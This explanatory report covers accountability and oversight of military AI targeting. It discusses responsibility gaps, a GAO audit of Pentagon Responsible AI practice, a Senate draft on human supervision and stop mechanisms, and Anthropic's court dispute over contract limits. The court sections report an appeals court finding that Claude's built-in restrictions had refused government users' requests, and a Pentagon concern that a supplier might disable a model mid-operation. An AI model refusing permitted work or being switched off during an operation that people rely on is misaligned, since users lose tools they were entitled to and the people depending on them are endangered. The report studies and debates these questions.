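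The monitor is the hardest to judge. Criminal law usually punishes a failure to act only if the person had a duty to act and was able to. A monitor who had ten seconds and an unclear picture can plausibly say they had no real chance to intervene. The Patriot officer whose order led to the loss of the F-18 in 2003 did not intend to fire.

The laws of war require forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If a drone is unsupervised and out of contact, no one can learn this in time to stop the attack, so the person who launches it should have much better evidence beforehand about what it will encounter.

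Approval is easier to judge, but the approver may have known very little. The Cove describes an imagined Australian officer who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2:47 in the morning. The officer has 90 seconds to decide, the legal adviser has 30, and the screen shows a confidence of 0.94. If that number is accurate, about six in 100 such recommendations are wrong. But it might only be the model's confidence that the object is a truck, whether military or civilian. An inquiry would judge whether a reasonable commander with the same information would have approved the strike, and the answer could depend on whether anyone had explained the number to the officer.

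### Whether delegation leaves a gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the responsibility-gap argument in 2007. It assumes that people deserve blame for a death only if they intended it or should have foreseen it, and could have prevented it. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a school bus. Neither the programmers nor the commander chose that target. The programmers had warned that the drone sometimes makes mistakes, and the commander had seen good test results. Punishing the drone would be pointless. Sparrow believes war is acceptable only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

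The usual reply is that the commander is responsible because they chose to send the drone. This is convincing if the commander knew, or could easily have found out, that the drone confuses buses with troop carriers, or sent it to search near a school at the end of lessons. In either case, sending it was reckless or negligent, and the drone's autonomy doesn't excuse the commander. A court-martial could also consider the written duty of "appropriate care" in Directive 3000.09.

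Criminal responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has been careful. Suppose tests show that a system misidentifies one target in 1,000, and a commander uses it against 2,000 targets. The commander should expect about two wrong strikes but cannot know which they will be. Knowing that some strikes will go wrong differs from intending to hit a particular wrong target, such as a bus. A commander who relies on human analysts is in the same position, so in either case there may be no one to convict.

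Delegation affects accountability more when a person could have avoided the mistake with ordinary care. A superior can discipline an analyst who does not bother to open a recent photograph. But if software fails to use the same photograph, no one was careless at that moment, so an inquiry has to look at the people who designed the software, chose its data, tested it and approved its use. Each of them may have made a small decision that seemed reasonable. They still share responsibility, but it may be spread so thinly that no one's share justifies punishment.

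Supporters also say that the state is liable in any case. A government can't disown a strike because software chose the target, but it owes reparation only if it broke a rule, and the rule on verification requires feasible checks, not perfect results. If its forces made every feasible check and still hit the bus, there may have been no violation. Even when a state does make reparation, that doesn't establish which officers should lose their commands.

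Keeping a person in the loop does not by itself settle who is responsible for a strike. DiNapoli warns that the phrase suggests humans are accountable without setting a minimum for what the person must know or do. He compares it to adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if the process is defined as driving the car, but only on the loop if it is defined as managing the car's speed. In a targeting centre, the officer who clicks "approve" could take the blame for a choice that software and other staff had largely made.

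In the Minab strike, people apparently made every decision that mattered, yet responsibility is still scattered among those who kept the databases, those who reviewed the site and those who approved the strike. A responsibility gap can therefore arise without any delegation to AI, which weakens the claim that such gaps are a special defect of autonomous weapons. The case also weakens the claim that someone will answer for a wrong strike as long as people make each decision.

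### Developers and contractors

A company that supplies targeting software is unlikely to face criminal charges unless its staff knowingly help to commit a crime. Civil claims in the United States are also difficult. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, military contractors have a defence against claims over faulty designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of dangers it knew about but the government did not.

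That last condition gives suppliers a reason to disclose known failures. It would be harder to apply to a model that is regularly updated, because the government may have approved an earlier version. The Pentagon can also require disclosure in its contracts. None of this reduces the state's responsibility, because a strike by its forces is its own act regardless of who wrote the software.

### The records an inquiry would need

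Investigators can tell a careless commander from an unlucky one only if they know what each person saw and when. The table lists the most useful records for investigating a strike that may have involved AI, along with the public evidence on Minab.

| Record | What it would help to establish | Public evidence on Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of the target data | Whether anyone could tell that the file was out of date | Reports describe outdated DIA data |
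| Analysts' notes and corrections | What the government already knew | A 2019 note reportedly sat in an unconnected tool |
| Warnings, and who dismissed them | Whether someone knowingly took a risk | Sources blame senior commanders, without naming them |
| Vetting requests and results | Whether forces made the feasible checks | Unclear |
| AI recommendations, rankings and confidence | Whether software affected the choice of target | Not public |
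| Model and software versions | Whether testers had approved what the staff were using | Not public |
| Names of approvers, and times when they opened the file and decided | Who made the decision, and how long they had | Not public |

The Cove proposes recording some of this as the decision is made. An operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's identifier and the source of the data, and the commander would acknowledge each one before authorising the strike. Staff would flag recommendations from a recently updated model or one with doubtful training data, which would trigger a review afterwards. A legal adviser would ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. That question is worth asking, but the other evidence may also be wrong, as the official database was at Minab.

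Investigators also need the model's original output, not just its version number. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so running the old version again may not reproduce what the commander saw. Storing these outputs is unlikely to be an obstacle for a system that handles as much data as Maven does.

Logged review times are useful, but an officer can have a file open for two minutes without reading it. The log should therefore also record which images the officer opened and how often the officer refused a target.

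Records also have to reach people who can act on them. According to Cohen, Central Command shared what investigators learned from their interviews with only a handful of officers, though the findings might have helped other commanders avoid similar mistakes while strikes on Iran continued. In a July letter, Senator Kaine asked Hegseth how analysts can report concerns about a target, how staff then review it, and why the school stayed on the list for years (Senator Kaine's office, 2026). A complete log of the AI's recommendations would not show why the school stayed on the list unless it also included the analyst's 2019 note.

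## Who should set the limits and check them

Records like these help only if someone outside the military can demand them and act on what they contain. But the Pentagon writes most of the limits on military AI, interprets them and checks whether its own staff have followed them. Congress has more authority than the Pentagon but has used little of it. In 2026 an AI company tried to keep two limits in its contracts, and the Pentagon excluded it as a security risk. Governments have discussed a treaty since 2014, but none is in force.

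### The Pentagon checking itself

The department knows more than anyone else about the systems it uses. Its officers know what a crew can do in ten seconds, and its testers see secret test results. Senior officials use that knowledge in their reviews under Directive 3000.09, but those reviews apply only to weapons. For AI in general, the department relies on guidelines it calls Responsible AI.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed those guidelines in a report dated 14 October 2026. *Artificial Intelligence* traces them to a 2021 memorandum in which the deputy defense secretary set six basic tenets. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. The Pentagon's digital and AI office writes the guidance, and the military services and agencies carry out most of it.

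GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Special Operations Command, and asked each about one AI project, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Nine of the ten had established oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.
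- Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output after deployment.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.

The four offices that reported no risks may be a greater concern than those that reported some, because an office that found a risk has at least looked for one.

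GAO warns against generalising from the ten projects, a small sample of the 378 the department had counted by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The offices answered the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy put more emphasis on speed, so their answers can't show whether practice has since improved or worsened.

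The evidence about the people who run the programme is firmer. By February 2026, the Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Its working council, where the services are supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were still incomplete. Bot Mutiny notes that the Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, and that the Air Force found that suppliers revealed too little about their models.

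GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The department agreed to both by email, but it had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR. Officials had already told the auditors that the division was unlikely to fill its vacancies during a reorganisation. GAO can't force the department to act, and the guidelines, which Czyz described as a memo, are not binding.

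In a January speech, Hegseth complained of staffing and committee cycles that last months or years, and argued that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels of Georgetown University disputes that there is such a trade-off. He told Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI", because testing shows troops what a system can and can't do. Hegseth's argument is strongest for easily corrected tools such as office software, and much weaker for target recognition, where a mistake can kill someone before anybody corrects it.

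The department has also concentrated several roles in one official, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. His job is to speed up new technology. In August 2025 the department moved the digital and AI office, which is responsible for the AI guidelines, under him. He is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The other two can still refuse, but no equivalent check exists outside the weapons reviews.

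Independent testing could make up for some of this. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office assesses weapons separately from the people who buy them, reports to Congress as well as to the defense secretary. But Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in 2025, and the Pentagon has since proposed the two-thirds budget cut that Liang reported.

### Rules that outsiders cannot read

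GAO's auditors could question officials and examine internal documents, but most people who want to judge the Pentagon's plans can't. For example, the revised targeting manual hasn't been published, so an outside lawyer can't check whether its passage on AI initiating actions covers strikes.

Some secrecy is justified. If the Pentagon published how long a defensive gun waits before firing, or which radar returns it treats as hostile, an enemy could plan an attack around those settings. Rules about who must approve an attack on people reveal much less, although an enemy might learn from them that US forces will sometimes respond slowly. The Pentagon could publish these rules and withhold the technical settings. It has released comparable documents, including the 2018 manual and the 2023 directive.

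Members of Congress can see more than the public, but those who learn something worrying in a classified briefing can't repeat it to voters or show it to an outside engineer. Secrecy also hides evidence that might help the Pentagon's case. If senior reviewers have rejected dangerous weapons, publishing even the number of rejections would show that the review has some effect.

### What the Senate has drafted

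The most detailed attempt to put limits into law is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June 2026. Liang reports that the limits largely follow a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons had introduced two days earlier. The committee's Republican majority accepted the limits into the main text.

| Clause in the Senate draft | What it would change |
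|---|---|
| People must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force | Puts the directive's flexible standard into law without adding a minimum |
| Systems must allow human supervision and include ways to intervene or stop | Could go beyond the directive, which demands a timely way to stop only for operator-supervised weapons |
| Fail-safes must let people take manual control | Makes manual control a legal requirement |
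| Controllers must receive adequate monitoring data | Gives supervisors a claim to more than an icon on a map, depending on what "adequate" means |
| Systems must keep records of the data and logic behind target selection | Preserves evidence that an inquiry would need after a wrong strike |
| Systems must comply with the law of war, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | Mostly restates existing duties |
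| The department must keep its senior review of autonomous weapons and meet set testing criteria | Stops a defense secretary from abolishing the review alone |
| The operational testing office must check that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt | Gives more work to an office that faces a large budget cut |
| The department must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Lets one service learn from another's mistakes |
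| AI and autonomous systems may not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon | Turns a policy commitment into a legal ban |

The draft would require a human to supervise the system ("on the loop") but not to approve each decision, which is close to what the revised targeting doctrine foresees. If supervision must be possible throughout an attack, the supervision clause would rule out some weapons that the directive allows, such as drones that keep operating after losing their radio link. If a weapon only needs to have a supervised mode, the clause would change little.

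Liang describes the committee's draft as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons, and the draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would also create a command for robotics and autonomous systems, and that provision could supply some of the legislation that Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command needs. The committee left out the ban on using AI for nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed on 2 June. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

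None of these clauses was law in early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' versions of the defence bill in mid-October. By then the full House had passed its version, H.R. 8800, but the Senate version had cleared only its committee. The two chambers must agree on a single text before the president can sign it, and The Washington Sun reported on 3 December that lawmakers were still considering export controls on AI chips for the bill. The clauses on autonomous weapons could therefore still change or be dropped.

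Individual members of Congress can put pressure on the department without a new law. Senator Gallego's letter about the rapid rewrite of Directive 3000.09, for example, puts a concern on record and can prompt an official to explain a decision. But he would need a majority to compel an answer or stop the rewrite.

### Limits in law or in policy

The main reason to put the limits in a statute is that neither Hegseth nor a successor could cancel them alone. A law would also give auditors a firmer standard, because Congress would find it harder to overlook a GAO report that an office had broken a statute than one that an office had ignored a memo. It would also spare suppliers from negotiating the country's policy on autonomous weapons one contract at a time.

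Opponents of legislation have a good argument against putting detailed rules in law. Congress amends laws slowly, while engineers may update a model every month, and a definition written for current drones may not cover future AI agents. Numerical limits are especially risky, and even ARI's five-second minimum needs an exemption for urgent defence.

This argument applies more to fixing technical settings in law than to legislating at all. Congress could specify which decisions need a person's approval, what records the military must keep and who must test a system, and let the department set times and distances. The Senate draft does most of this but does not specify which decisions need approval.

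Enforcement would still be difficult. US courts have usually declined to review military strikes abroad, so the family of someone killed by an unlawful autonomous attack would probably not get a ruling. Congress would have to rely on hearings, reporting requirements and its control of the budget. Those tools work only if members want to use them and know what happened, so the records and the incident repository may matter more than the draft's general statement about human judgement.

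### Two clauses in Anthropic's contract

A company can set a limit faster than Congress because it only has to write the limit into its terms of use. Anthropic did this with Claude, its family of language models, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. Its terms for the military allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

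The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

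Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models fail, not as second-guessing of military operations, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic also objected on principle, believing that dropping the limits would contradict the purpose it was founded for.

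The department argued that the law and the government should decide how the military uses its tools. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives that he found their concerns understandable, but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises a later memorandum by Michael about a practical concern. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that this raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

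At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

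### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Government lawyers no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had "backdoor" access to models the military was using, and they conceded that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin thought the threat to use the Defense Production Act did not fit with a genuine fear of sabotage, because that law would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. She accepted that the department is free to choose another supplier.

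A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the second law. Its ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) rests on that law's broader definition of risk. The law Lin applied concerns sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product in a way that denies its function. The majority held that Anthropic's motives did not matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

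The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In its view, the department had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it favoured regulating AI. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it meant deliberate and deceptive acts, not a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes.

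The two courts differed in how they weighed similar evidence about Claude's reliability. The appeals court noted that restrictions in the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. She also found that the two disputed limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them through software nor see how the department used its models. The appeals court also considered future versions, because the department can't rely on systems "trapped in amber" and Anthropic shapes each new version through training.

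The exclusion under the 2018 law therefore remains in place, while Lin has set aside the other designation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings favouring the executive. Three cases are suggestive, but too few to support a confident forecast.

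### What other suppliers accepted

In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted that standard for classified work in February.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic. The published wording allows all lawful purposes, but says OpenAI's AI will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restricts less than it seems to, because the department's policy, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI also kept some practical control by running its models in the cloud, with its own safety software, rather than installing them on weapons. A cloud model can't guide a drone after jamming cuts the drone's link, but it could still help choose the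 target before launch.

Google reportedly agreed in April to let the department use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose. The contract reportedly states that the AI should not be used for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If that account is right, Google and Anthropic expressed a similar concern, but only Anthropic insisted on a binding restriction.

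Suppliers that accepted the terms could still face the designation given to Anthropic, because any company that trains a model to refuse some requests has the kind of influence that the appeals court described. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, also criticises the ruling for increasing contractors' uncertainty. The department can answer that it has no reason to exclude a supplier that accepts its terms, but the majority's reading of the law would let it act against other suppliers if that policy changed.

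### Should a supplier restrict lawful use?

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. A commander who has planned an operation around a program needs to know that it will run.

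Another objection is democratic, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A person who welcomes one supplier's ban on autonomous weapons might object if another refused to let its model help defend an ally because it disliked the ally's government. And if each supplier sets its own limits, what a military unit may do could depend on whose model its software uses.

But "lawful" is a weak limit here, because a contract for any lawful use permits nearly everything the department's own policy permits, and the department can rewrite that policy. A supplier may also know better than its customer where a product fails. If a manufacturer warns that an engine is unsafe above a certain temperature, the air force does not normally treat the warning as a challenge to civilian control. Anthropic's argument about reliability resembles that warning, so the objection about democracy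 applies much more strongly to its argument from the company's values.

A supplier's limits are reasonable if it states them before signing, because the military can then accept them or buy elsewhere. But a supplier that could disable a system halfway through an operation would endanger people who had relied on it. Lin's findings indicate that Anthropic's two clauses were limits stated before signing. The department feared a shutdown during an operation, and future versions of a model could give that fear some basis even if the current version does not. A contract could address it by guaranteeing that a delivered version will keep working for a fixed period, and by requiring notice and testing before any update.

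Even a supplier that wins such terms can do little to set national policy, because the department can replace it. Hegseth pointed this out when he told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. When the department changes suppliers, the limits in the old contract no longer apply, so contracts are a poor substitute for a rule that covers every system.

### The talks at the United Nations

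A national law would not bind China or Russia, which is the main reason to seek an international one. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. In 2023, they assigned a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement. Much of the group's work follows a two-part approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest.

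The group was scheduled to meet twice in 2026, in March and around the start of September, before a review conference of the convention's members in November. The UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross had urged governments to finish negotiating a binding treaty by that year. An agreement in November would not have legal force immediately, because a new protocol to the convention takes effect six months after 20 states accept it. It would bind only states that accept it, and the United States would also need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate.

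The talks proceed by consensus, which gives every participant a veto. Because the countries whose weapons matter most can't be outvoted, they have a reason to keep negotiating, but any of them can also delay an agreement indefinitely. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out the forces most likely to use such weapons on a large scale.

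The United States has long held that the existing law of war covers autonomous weapons, and has preferred voluntary standards to a new treaty. In late 2025 it was one of the few countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution calling for further work towards an agreement. Its objection has some merit, but a treaty could still add what the general law lacks, such as limits on how long a weapon may search for targets or a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

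The main voluntary standard is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and more than 50 countries have endorsed. They say they will review the legality of military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, train personnel to avoid automation bias, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final text of November 2023 does not. The declaration creates no legal duties and no body to check compliance, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it. The understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement is even less detailed.

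Even a binding treaty would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their range, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may look identical to one that does not. A military could show inspectors drones that require approval, then remove the requirement overnight with a software update. Logs of who approved each attack would be better evidence, but they would reveal how a force fights, so few governments would willingly show them to a rival.
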